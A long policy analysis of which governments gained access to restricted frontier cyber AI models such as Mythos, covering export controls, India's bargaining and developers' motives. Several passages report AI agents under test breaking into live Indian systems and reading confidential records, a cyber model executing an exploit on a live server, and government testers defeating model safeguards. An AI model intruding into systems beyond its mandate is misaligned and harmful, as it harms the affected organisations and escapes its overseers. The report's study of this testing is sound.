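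Singapore took steps that did not require access to Mythos. On the day of Tan's speech, the Cyber Security Agency wrote to the boards of all critical infrastructure operators, asking them to review their risks. Tan told organisations to find forgotten internet-facing systems, patch faster and monitor continuously instead of relying on periodic audits. The government was also building its own AI tools for testing software and patches, and planned to extend them to infrastructure operators.

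After the June export order, the opposition MP Kenneth Tiong asked how Singapore would secure access and how far behind the frontier it could acceptably be. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information replied on 7 July that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access, and that Singapore would use several providers. It did not say how far behind would be acceptable. It argued that capable models were already available for most uses, and that frontier access mattered only for a small share of demand, such as advanced research and cybersecurity. That argument is reasonable for the economy as a whole, but cybersecurity is why governments wanted Mythos.

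ORF Middle East, a think tank in Dubai, took Tan's statement to acknowledge that restricted releases may be permanent. It recommended that governments stay able to leave any one supplier. Chinese open-weight models can help with this, but the think tank warned that buyers still cannot inspect the training data or rule out hidden backdoors. Moving from an American model to a Chinese one would therefore replace one dependency with another.

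Singapore kept seeking cooperation with developers. On 12 June, the day of the export order, it signed a memorandum with Microsoft on testing frontier models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). On 14 October, Anthropic agreed to hold technical exchanges with the government on evaluating its models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). The agreement also covers incident response (CNA, 2026, *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*). It is not publicly known whether Singapore has since received a Mythos model.

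### The Emirati request

The United Arab Emirates wanted to influence the rules. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, said shortly after the export controls ended that "trusted partners and strategic partners" should be included in the process. He told Axios that countries could then apply similar standards in controlling the technology, "rather than having something that gets imposed" (Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*).

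Sharaf was asking for the Emirates to help design the controls, as well as for access to the models. A partner with that role would know in advance what security it had to provide and when it might lose a model. In return, it would presumably have to enforce the standards at home, including against users that Washington distrusts. Singapore's approach is safer if the United States refuses to share these decisions, but it gives Singapore no influence over them. Nothing public shows that Washington has given the Emirates the role it wanted.

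### NATO turns to OpenAI

The NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July came a week after the controls ended. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, said any capability available to adversaries was also available to allies if they moved first. For restricted models, though, an ally could move first only if the developer, and possibly Washington, allowed it. Stanciuc expected the official summit to barely mention the subject.

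NATO's access to OpenAI's models is much better documented than its reported access to Mythos. On 17 November OpenAI announced in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that it was supplying advanced cyber models to NATO's core institutions through the alliance's communications agency. NATO's use had gone well beyond a trial to regular work, reaching up to 300 billion tokens in a month. That is enough for about 3,000 simulated network attacks at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt that UK AISI set for Mythos Preview.

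The arrangement covers NATO's institutions, so member states still need their own arrangements. France's ANSSI, agencies in Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry also have access through OpenAI's Daybreak programme, according to Zorz (2026), *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*.

Some of these agencies have found real flaws. Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik's network equipment, and confirmed that the company's fixes stopped the attacks it had seen. ENISA found four flaws in software that EU institutions use. It also reviewed 27 software projects with the EU institutions' emergency team, using models from several developers. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws from that review and confirmed about 84 (95%).

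Dylan Browne, who heads NATO's communications agency, said that experience with the models would help the agency "evaluate competing solutions". Comparing suppliers is ordinary purchasing practice, but by mentioning it Browne also told OpenAI that NATO may choose another supplier.

### The international network of AI institutes

Many of these governments already belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which might have been expected to help. The network first met in November 2024, and its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

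The members test models together mainly to improve their testing methods, for instance by checking whether different institutes get the same results from the same test. Their first exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, and the second compared Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. A third tested AI agents, including how they handle sensitive information and cyber tasks. Anyone could download the models in the first two exercises, so the institutes did not need early access.

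No published evidence shows that membership alone has given a country access to an unreleased model. Singapore helped lead the first exercise but still had no access to Mythos in May 2026. South Korea was also a member when Lee complained about Britain's advantage. When allies did get Mythos, the recipients they named were mostly cybersecurity agencies and banks, which wanted it for defence.

Direct agreements between an institute and a developer have probably mattered more. Anthropic announced a memorandum with Australia and compared it to existing arrangements with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan that involved "early access and technical information sharing". Japan's institute may therefore have seen models before release, but Anthropic did not name any models. The memorandum commits Anthropic to share findings about new capabilities and take part in joint evaluations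 with Australia's institute. The Australian Government's text describes "technical exchanges and collaborations", which could cover anything from a briefing to a test.

### Whether Pax Silica helped

Pax Silica is a US-led partnership to secure the supply of semiconductors, critical minerals and other things AI depends on, and to counter China's AI development. Nolan reported that its members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel, and that India joined in February 2026. Singapore signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026.

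Membership did not guarantee access, since Singapore was a member but did not have Mythos in May. Canada was not among the first signatories, yet it announced access on the same day as Japan. The export order in June applied to both members and non-members, and Britain reportedly failed to get an exemption. The EU and several European governments signed up while those controls were in force. The Commission could not confirm ENISA's access until more than two months later.

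Membership of Pax Silica could still have helped in private. But Washington might have favoured Japan and South Korea even if they had not signed, because they are important to the chip industry. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere told Axios that governments had concluded they should join Pax Silica, use American technology where they can and "build around what we can't". Cohere is a Canadian AI company that would gain if governments bought fewer American models.

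Australian analysts have proposed bargaining for access more directly. The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI* warned that governments might have to negotiate with each other for access, as Japan then did, and might still fail. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* suggested that Australia seek written access terms from American developers and approve their data centres only if they commit to letting Australians use the models. Such terms would give Australia something to withhold if a developer broke its promise, but the developer would still have to obey a US export order. The paper also recommended expanding the supply of gallium, a metal used in some chips, from outside China.

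## What governments of the Global South received

India's government is the only one in the Global South publicly known to have used a restricted American model. Its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, had Mythos by 3 November 2026, almost seven months after Anthropic announced the first version. No government in the Global South is publicly known to have tested an American frontier model before release. But there is little evidence either way for most of Africa, Latin America and developing Asia, so it goes too far to say that the whole Global South is shut out.

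The Global South includes countries in very different positions. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, sorts them by their AI capabilities and goals. India and Brazil want control over their own technology, while most African Union members put economic development first. Southeast Asian countries try to balance the rules that larger powers set, and small island states depend largely on outside institutions. A cyber model that India's CERT-In could deploy within weeks might be of little use to a government with no security team.

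### What the partner lists show

"Access" can mean that a government tests a model before release, that a government uses a restricted model later, or that private organisations in the country use one. Critics often don't distinguish between these. AIEONME's *Claude Mythos*, a paper from a small foundation concerned with Latin America, alleges "complete exclusion" from Project Glasswing and says that all of the first 50 or so organisations were in the United States or allied countries. The named partners were all American, but Anthropic did not name the other 40 or more, so the foundation could not check from public information where they were based.

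The claim became harder to defend in June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The Financial Times' source named 14 of them, and Glenbrook's list shows that these were India and 13 rich countries. At least two countries remain unnamed. One may be the United States, and the others could be anywhere. Anthropic also planned to expand its geographical reach "much further" later, but did not name countries or dates.

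It is unknown whether any African government asked for or received Mythos. The complaints come from commentators such as afrikacentrl, who asked in *The Agentic Year* who protects Africa's digital infrastructure if a coalition of American companies controls the world's cybersecurity. The question is fair, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic turned an African government away. Kenya belongs to the international network of AI institutes, but no member is known to have received an unreleased model through it.

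Latin America's position is equally unclear. The region accounts for 14% of worldwide visits to AI tools but only 1.12% of AI investment, according to a 2025 regional index cited by AIEONME. Many of its researchers move abroad and evaluate models in London, Washington or Singapore. Low investment and the loss of researchers help explain why a Latin American government would find it hard to test a frontier model, but they don't show whether any government in the region tried to get one.

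Some of these governments may at least have been briefed. Several governments and institutions had asked Anthropic for access or a briefing by May, according to UC Today's *Anthropic to Brief Central Banks as Mythos Triggers Financial Security Fears*. Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, whose members include Argentina, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa. It is unclear who attended or what they learned.

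In Southeast Asia, the government of Singapore, a rich country, told parliament in May that it had no access. It is not known whether the governments of Indonesia, Vietnam and their neighbours, or those of South Asia outside India, had any of the three kinds of access.

### India's route to Mythos

Indian companies were asking Anthropic for access to Mythos within ten days of the model's announcement. One97 Communications, which owns the payments app Paytm, and the payments companies Razorpay and Pine Labs wanted to use it to search their own systems for flaws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026).

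On 23 April finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman and IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw met the country's banks. ORF Middle East calls this an emergency meeting, while the public broadcaster's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (News On AIR, 2026) calls it "high-level". Sitharaman described the threat from the latest AI model as unprecedented. She told banks to hire the best security specialists available, report suspicious activity to CERT-In immediately and share intelligence about threats in real time, none of which required access to Mythos.

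In late May, unnamed officials told Bloomberg that Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, two of India's largest software companies, were checking their software for weaknesses that Mythos might exploit. Infosys was looking for ways to patch Finacle, its widely used banking software, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). It is unclear whether the companies had access to Mythos or were preparing with other tools.

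A few Indian organisations then joined Project Glasswing in the June expansion. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that there were fewer than ten, including both government and private bodies. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations disclosed names. That account is hard to reconcile with the government still asking for access in July. Perhaps the June group could use only Mythos Preview, and officials wanted Mythos 5. Gupta's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 was still limited to the original Glasswing participants in early July. Alternatively, the public body in the June group may not have been CERT-In.

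The US export order of 12 June particularly shocked India, Anthropic's second-largest market. At the G7 summit that month, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Indian officials then went to Washington for a Pax Silica meeting. They raised the worry that sudden restrictions could cut off AI systems Indians were already using, South Asian Herald (2026) reported.

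S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, said on 25 June that US officials had mentioned that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". He added, "I think that was an assurance" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’*). A headline collected in the OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026) suggests that the US side acknowledged talks with India about the rollout of Fable.

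Krishnan's wording suggests a remark in a meeting more than a signed commitment. The guarantee he described also covered only technology that India already had, so it did not help CERT-In get a new model. Even the American institutions that regained Mythos 5 the next day had no firm guarantee of that kind, because the Commerce Department could change its list at any time.

On 3 July Krishnan said that India was negotiating with Washington for a place in Glasswing (IANS, *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model*, 2026). Ten days later he said that US export restrictions remained a hurdle (IANS, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost*, 2026). The Commerce Department had already lifted its controls, but Anthropic was still consulting US officials about foreign partners, so the end of the legal ban seems to have changed little for India.

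### The 60 to 70 per cent estimate

While it waited, CERT-In set up a "war room", an isolated environment where staff used other AI models to find and fix software flaws. Krishnan called this a dry run for Mythos. The ministry also encouraged government departments to spend at least 15% of their IT budgets on cybersecurity.

Reports give two versions of Krishnan's estimate of how well the substitutes worked. IANS first reported that, by his estimate, existing models could do 60 to 70% of the testing work. Gupta quotes him as saying the models were "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos", and IANS used a similar version on 13 July.

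The difference matters because a model could handle two-thirds of the tasks and still fail at the hardest ones, such as building a complete attack. The gap between models in Anthropic's Firefox experiment was far wider than Krishnan's figure, so a single percentage for "capability" means little unless it refers to a particular task. Krishnan did not say which models CERT-In used or how anyone had measured them. The first version is more plausible, as a rough official guess. Much defensive work consists of finding and fixing ordinary flaws, which older models can help with.

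### Later use is not pre-release testing

IT ministry sources said on 3 November that CERT-In had Mythos but would route material to it slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", Free Press Journal reported. The agency planned to use limited data in an isolated environment. Like ENISA, it had reason to worry about exposing sensitive information to a foreign company's model.

Approved organisations were already using the model, so CERT-In could no longer influence whether Anthropic released it. CERT-In wanted to find flaws in Indian software, whereas UK AISI tests new models to judge how dangerous they are. Nothing published suggests that Anthropic asked CERT-In to assess the model or its safeguards.

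This kind of access may well be more valuable to an Indian bank or power company than a test report, but it gives the government no warning of upcoming models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 six days after the ministry's sources spoke, and it is not known whether CERT-In saw it before the release or has received it since.

### Whether exclusion does harm

The best-supported complaint is that poorer countries run the same operating systems, browsers and network equipment as rich ones, with fewer specialists to protect them. Tuhu Nugraha, an Indonesian analyst, argues in Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* that they also get less warning of new AI risks, and that their institutions are less able to cope when something goes wrong.

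In October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, disclosed that AI models under test had broken into live Indian systems and read confidential records, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026). None of the affected organisations noticed. They learned of the intrusions from the companies that provided the models, The New Indian Express reported in *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026). If organisations in a country with a large software industry missed these intrusions, those in countries with fewer specialists would probably miss similar ones.

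One reply is that patches protect users everywhere, since a hospital in Lagos can install the same update as a hospital in Boston. This argument is strong for common software that updates automatically.

It is weaker for everything else. Anthropic calls checking, reporting and patching flaws the new bottleneck in cybersecurity. Organisations that update slowly remain exposed to attackers who learn about a flaw from its patch. Nobody abroad is likely to repair code that a government wrote for itself, such as a national payment or identity system.

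Nugraha also complains that AI systems have built-in assumptions about acceptable risk and social context that may not fit the countries that use them. This is not very persuasive for finding software flaws, because a flaw in Windows is the same in Jakarta as in London, but it matters more for safeguards. A filter trained mostly on English could miss a dangerous request in Hausa or Tamil, and a tester in London might not think to try one. It is unknown whether Mythos has this weakness, but the joint test in ten languages by the international network of AI institutes suggests that testing for it is feasible.

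Developers can point out, mostly correctly, that few of these governments have a body able to run the tests. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres in Africa, less than 6% of the American total, and list technical staff in government among the requirements for AI oversight. But a shortage of expert evaluators is a poor reason to refuse a working model to a national cyber agency that wants to scan its own code. The argument is also partly circular, since people learn to evaluate strong models by using them. Latin American researchers working abroad already have some of the skills.

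The complaint that these governments have no say in release decisions is accurate, but it applies to almost every government outside the United States. It is hard to tell whether even Britain's test results changed a launch. The complaint is better directed at how companies and the US government make these decisions than at how they treat poorer countries specifically. India has a stronger claim than most to be consulted, because Indian organisations were broken into during tests in which its government is not known to have taken part.

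Wider sharing also creates more opportunities for a model to leak. Elets CIO's *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026) describes reports, which had emerged by late April, that unauthorised users may have briefly accessed Mythos through private online forums. According to ORF Middle East, Switzerland's financial regulator warned that uncontrolled, broad availability of such models would itself be a "systemic risk".

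Leaks are a real danger, but at the time of those reports Anthropic had only about 50 partners, and all the named ones were American, so excluding poorer countries had not prevented the problem. A developer can also let an agency use a model through a monitored account without giving it the weights. The risk of leaks supports setting security conditions for each recipient much more strongly than it supports excluding whole countries.

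### Chinese open-weight models

A government that does not want to wait can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on its own computers. In April the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4-Pro and V4-Flash at about one-seventh the price of Claude Opus 4.7. CAISI judged V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, according to ORF Middle East. UK AISI later estimated that V4-Pro's cyber abilities were four to seven months behind.

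Nobody in Washington or Beijing can switch off a model once a government has its own copy. Gupta reported that Indian companies were considering the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Qwen after the June order, partly because they could run them cheaply on domestic infrastructure and adapt them freely. Companies that switch may not switch back quickly, since each change of model requires new tests and regulatory certification.

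Even small open models can recognise some of the flaws that made Mythos famous. AIEONME reports that the security firm AISLE tried eight such models on a flaw that Mythos had found in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight detected it. But AISLE started from a flaw that was already known, and finding an unknown one among millions of lines of code is much harder.

For defence, the main weakness of an open-weight model is that attackers can download it on the same day, so it can help a government catch up but gives it no head start. Besides the risk of hidden backdoors, there is a political risk. ORF Middle East expects US agencies to scrutinise companies that adopt Chinese models on a large scale, much as they did with the telecoms company Huawei.

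Just Security's *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability Is Testing the Limits of U.S.-India Tech Cooperation* found little desire in India to turn to Chinese models and said that Indian law forbids storing data on Chinese servers. That restriction matters less for open-weight models, which can run entirely on servers in India.

### National models

India is also trying to build its own alternative. In July the government asked two domestic developers, Sarvam and BharatGen, to improve their models until they matched Mythos, according to Angel One's *Indian Government Working with Sarvam and BharatGen for Mythos-like AI Models* (2026). The government had already selected Sarvam and 11 other startups from more than 500 proposals to build AI models, according to its press office, PIB. These models use Indian data and languages, so building them could also teach people in India how to test foreign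 models in those languages.

Matching Mythos will be difficult. According to Just Security's article, India could not yet build a leading language model, and US licensing for advanced chips was so unpredictable that approvals which once took weeks now take months. After the June shutdown, one proposal in India was for a $5 billion fund, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. The fund would equal less than 2% of American private investment in AI in 2025, which was $285.9 billion by the figures Cai and Guan cite.

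Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's cyber skills to general gains in coding and reasoning. This suggests that a model made only for finding flaws in code may not match those skills, though it might cost far less than a general one. Most other governments in the Global South have even less money and computing power to try building one.

### Regional bodies, the United Nations and bargaining

Smaller countries could pool their specialists. Nugraha proposes regional sandboxes, where regulators would supervise tests of new technology, and a "Digital Non-Aligned Movement" whose members would share warnings and bargain together. Cai and Guan recommend that regions recognise one another's testing tools, which could save countries from duplicating work. A joint body could employ experts that no single member could afford, and it could practise on open-weight models.

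It would still need a developer's consent to test a restricted model. Its members would also have to agree on priorities. Cai and Guan expect only loose cooperation on particular issues, because these countries differ so much in their capabilities and in whose technology they depend on.

Every member state has a vote in the United Nations General Assembly, which passed two resolutions in 2024 on AI for development and on helping poorer countries build their capabilities. In August 2025 it agreed to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. These can spread knowledge, but neither tests models, and the Assembly cannot order an American company to share one. Cai and Guan argue that countries are included only when they can evaluate models for themselves, however many agreements they have signed. Their Chinese university has some interest in that conclusion, because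 China promotes open models as its own offer to these countries, but they are right that the UN process does not give countries the ability to evaluate models.

India mostly relied on direct bargaining. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that the country should not settle for "discretionary access" and should ask for the same treatment as an ally, or at least for transparent rules. India had a large market, security ties with the United States and a place in Pax Silica, but CERT-In still waited up to 210 days. A country with few paying customers and no such ties has much less to bargain with, so it would gain more than India from published rules on who qualifies.

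## Why developers share with some governments and not others

Developers mostly say they give governments early access because government testers are skilled and defenders need a head start. Those reasons fit much of what the companies did, but they do not explain why allies with capable agencies sometimes waited for months. Pressure from Washington explains several of those waits, though probably not the first, in April 2026.

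### What the developers have said

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their work with CAISI and UK AISI. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic credited governments with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it wanted to work with "allied governments that bring deep expertise" in machine learning, national security and measurement.

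Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 mainly to gain time. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it said it expected cyber capabilities like the model's to spread before long, possibly to people who would not use them safely. In June it predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also admitted that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to release such capabilities to everyone.

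OpenAI criticised that approach in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026). It argued that limiting such models to "a very small number of approved partners" was a mistake because attackers would not wait. It proposed several levels of access, with stricter vetting for more powerful or permissive models. OpenAI planned to expand access first for American federal, state and local defenders, "in the coming days", and then for "trusted democratic allies" over time. In a paper on security for its OpenAI for Countries programme, it wrote that working closely with the US government "best advances democratic AI".

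Donny Greenberg, Anthropic's witness at the European Parliament in July, gave a vaguer explanation, telling MEPs that the past month had shown that the company's technology brought "additional geopolitical complexity", White reported. He repeated the argument about time, saying competitors would have similar cyber models within months, but did not explain why European agencies should have less time than American ones.

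Google DeepMind, which is based in London, let the British institute do something close to pre-release testing when other large developers did not. It signed with CAISI more than two years later. This looks like a preference for the nearest government, although DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is American.

### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

Companies choose which reasons to publish and are unlikely to announce that they fear a regulator or want a contract. The reasons above also predicted the companies' behaviour poorly. Two months after OpenAI criticised very short lists of partners, it released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. Anthropic praised UK AISI's skill in 2025, then released Mythos 5.1 a year later without giving the institute early access or explaining why.

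Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Anthropic's admission about its safeguards was awkward for a company that sells safe AI. The public release of Fable 5 a week later supported the admission, because the model had strong safeguards but Anthropic was still trying to stop them from blocking harmless requests.

OpenAI also took some risk in objecting to the government's role in June, since officials had just forced a competitor to withdraw two models. OpenAI wrote that such an access process should not become "the long-term default". It complied because it thought this was the surest way to a wider release within weeks, and it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. The objection is good evidence that OpenAI wanted more customers than the government would allow, but weaker evidence of which foreign governments it would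 have served first.

### What each motive predicts

Conduct is a better guide, provided the possible motives predict different things.

| Possible motive | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Legal or political pressure from the home government | Foreign access stops when Washington objects and resumes when it relents |
| Fear of leaks or theft | Access depends on an organisation's security, whatever its country |
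| Skill of the testers | The best testing institutes get models first |
| Time for defenders | Those who maintain widely used software come first, whatever their country |
| Scarce computing power | Heavy users wait, and the list grows with the developer's capacity |
| Government contracts | Developers favour governments that buy from them |
| Goodwill before regulation | Offers come shortly before a government gains new powers |
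| Reluctance to give evidence to a regulator | Bodies that can impose fines come last, even behind other agencies of the same government |
| Alliance ties | US allies come before other countries, and the closest allies come first |

### Pressure from Washington

Foreign access to Mythos 5 stopped with the export order in June, and Britain regained its early access after the White House withdrew its request in October. Both events fit the first motive closely.

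The US government may have had similar influence in the spring, before it issued any order. Anthropic held that it needed US clearance before giving foreign governments access, according to a CNBC report relayed by Quartz (2026). A person familiar with the EU's talks told Bloomberg that access for the EU would probably require US approval. No published rule required such clearance in May, so either officials asked for it informally or Anthropic decided to seek it.

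On 26 June, OpenAI wrote that it was limiting GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but on 8 July a White House official told Axios that no permission was "required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts can be true if the request was not legally binding. Each side had a reason to prefer its own version. A company can deflect foreign complaints by citing Washington's request, and officials had promised in the June executive order not to license models.

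Pressure explains the first access list less well, because nobody has reported that officials objected to foreign partners while Anthropic was drawing it up.

### Government contracts

Contracts explain little about why Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with the US government. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk and was fighting it in court, yet federal agencies began testing the model, Axios reported. On 17 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met officials at the White House, which wanted wider access to the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

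Anthropic may have hoped to win the business back. By the end of April the White House was preparing a measure that would let agencies use Anthropic's models despite the Pentagon's label, according to The Next Web. It seems to have helped that officials badly wanted the company's model. But sharing the model did not protect Anthropic from pressure over contracts. On 5 June a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

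### Leaks, defenders and computing power

Anthropic's fear of leaks affected the terms of access more than the number of recipients. The Next Web reported that a small group of unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Even so, within weeks the company proposed more than doubling its list of about 50 organisations, and in June it added about 150. Each new organisation first had to meet security requirements, which is consistent with a fear of leaks. That fear does not explain why Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, because some foreign agencies had already met its requirements for earlier models.

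The first Glasswing list is fairly consistent with the aim of giving defenders time. Most of the named partners were companies whose software or equipment many others rely on, and none was a government body. All eleven were American, which could partly reflect where such companies are based. The June expansion fits the aim even better, since Anthropic chose organisations by how many people an attack on their code could affect. But the aim cannot explain why UK AISI had the model so early, because the institute tests models and does not maintain widely used software. Anthropic needs a separate reason for that, such as the institute's skill.

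Computing power is the least convincing explanation for leaving out a particular government. Anthropic said it had enough, but The Next Web reported that it was considering raising money partly to run Mythos on a larger scale, so that claim may have been optimistic. A shortage would be a good reason to refuse another 70 companies that wanted to scan all their code, but one EU agency could have agreed to a usage limit.

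### OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2026

On 11 May OpenAI offered the EU its model GPT-5.5-Cyber, while Anthropic had made no comparable offer of Mythos Preview. Both companies were subject to US authority, both had signed the EU's Code of Practice, and neither could yet be fined under the AI Act. These shared conditions cannot explain the difference, but the two cases differed in many other ways.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
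|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version of a public model | Mythos Preview, never released to the public |
| Access at the time | Vetted defenders, in a preview that began on 7 May | About 50 organisations |
| White House | No known objection | Reportedly opposed about 70 more organisations in late April |
| Pentagon | No known dispute | Supply-chain-risk label and a court case |
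| Computing power | No known complaint from officials | Officials reportedly feared a shortage, which Anthropic denied |

The difference between the models may matter most. According to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer security requests and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. In one example, a user asks the model to test an exploit on a live server. GPT-5.5 refuses, even in the version for approved defenders, while GPT-5.5-Cyber carries out the attack. This matters to professional testers, but anyone in Europe could already use the underlying model, whereas Mythos Preview was not on sale anywhere.

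Commentators disagreed about how much Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber differed in capability. Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency* calls Mythos "more powerful", while policy writer Anton Leicht's *Cut Off* (May 2026) describes GPT-5.5-Cyber as "reportedly similar". UK AISI's results are consistent with both views, because it made only ten attempts with each model at its simulated corporate attack. The widest gap was between the newer Mythos Preview, which succeeded six times, and GPT-5.5, which succeeded once. If those two models were equally capable, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 6% of the time.

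OpenAI also had a commercial reason to offer Europe access. Tech Brew thought the offer was probably as much about competing with Anthropic as about diplomacy. It quoted George Osborne, who led the offer for OpenAI, as saying that cyber AI should be available to Europe's "many defenders, not just the few". The Commission immediately praised the offer, and its spokesman contrasted a company "proactively offering" access with one that had only had "good exchanges" with officials. *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the Commission had not yet begun to discuss access with Anthropic, despite four or five meetings, but other reports describe weeks of requests. If Tolomia is right, it goes too far to say that Anthropic had refused.

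Anthropic also had more to lose by annoying Washington. Axios reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress on 30 April that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company. The White House had just objected to a longer list of American and other partners, so supplying the EU without its approval would have been a considerable risk. OpenAI had no such dispute and had consulted federal security officials about its programme.

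Later releases help separate the effect of the models' abilities from that of the companies' relations with the administration. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol rivalled Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits while producing about a third as much text. In June the government asked OpenAI to hold that model back too, even though the company had better relations with officials. But in September ENISA got access to GPT-6 Astra much sooner after its release than it had to Mythos 5, although OpenAI thought Astra might reach the company's "critical" level of cyber risk. If only the models' abilities mattered, access to Astra should have been slow as well, so the companies' own choices or different treatment by officials must explain some of the gap.

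### Fear of the European regulator

OpenAI's offer in May included the EU AI Office, which would be able to fine the company from August. This suggests that developers don't always avoid giving evidence to regulators. However, OpenAI had little to lose, because GPT-5.5 was already on the European market and subject to the AI Act.

Anthropic, by contrast, could argue that the Act did not cover Mythos Preview, and supplying the model to a European body might have weakened that argument. When it offered access at the end of May, it chose ENISA, which cannot impose fines. The choice is consistent with a reluctance to give the regulator evidence it could use against the company, but also with Glasswing's purpose, since ENISA, unlike the AI Office, protects networks.

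Both companies' offers came within three months of the AI Office gaining its powers, as one would expect if they wanted goodwill. The timing is weak evidence, though, because the models had only appeared in April. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out that EU regulators still depended on companies to volunteer access, so the companies could easily earn goodwill by offering it.

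Developers can also share models to earn goodwill in Washington. OpenAI has argued that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, under a single national regime that replaces separate state laws. Working closely with CAISI helps OpenAI argue for this, and a company that prefers one federal regulator to fifty state ones would benefit from a strong CAISI.

### Why Britain came early

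Britain has skilled testers, a close alliance with the United States and no power to fine a developer for withholding a model. Any of these could explain why it would get access before the EU, so it is hard to tell which matter without comparing Britain with other governments.

Developers changed their products in response to what the testers found, which is good evidence that skill mattered. From May 2025, UK AISI attacked the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. It produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and the two teams met roughly once a week. OpenAI gave the testers versions of its models without some safeguards and let them read the reasoning of the systems that monitor users. Anthropic restructured its safeguards because the government testers found a way to disguise harmful requests. CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT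 Agent and used them to build an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day.

But access also builds skill. Anthropic wrote that long collaboration lets outside teams learn its systems deeply and find more complex weaknesses. An institute that never gets a model before release cannot build the same track record, so developers who choose partners by track record will tend to keep the ones they have.

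The alliance between the United States and Britain mattered partly because their institutes worked together directly. They tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in December 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. In 2025, NIST again reported a partnership with the British institute, this time in CAISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that agreed to American testing could include Britain with little extra negotiation.

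Being a U.S. ally in the broader sense is a much weaker predictor of early access. All 14 countries named in reports of the June expansion were "friendly to the U.S.", in the words of a TechCrunch report reproduced by Glenbrook. Seven of them belong to the EU, yet the EU's own cybersecurity agency had to wait for access, which it got by September at the latest. Canada and Australia are close allies, and their AI institutes, like Britain's, cannot fine developers, but neither institute is known to have tested an American frontier model before release. Being an ally with weak legal powers was not enough to get a government the early access Britain has.

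The American case shows that developers sometimes give more access to a government that can hurt them. The Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's newest models in June, and Anthropic responded by promising US agencies earlier and fuller access. A company cannot easily escape its home government the way it can keep a restricted model out of Europe.

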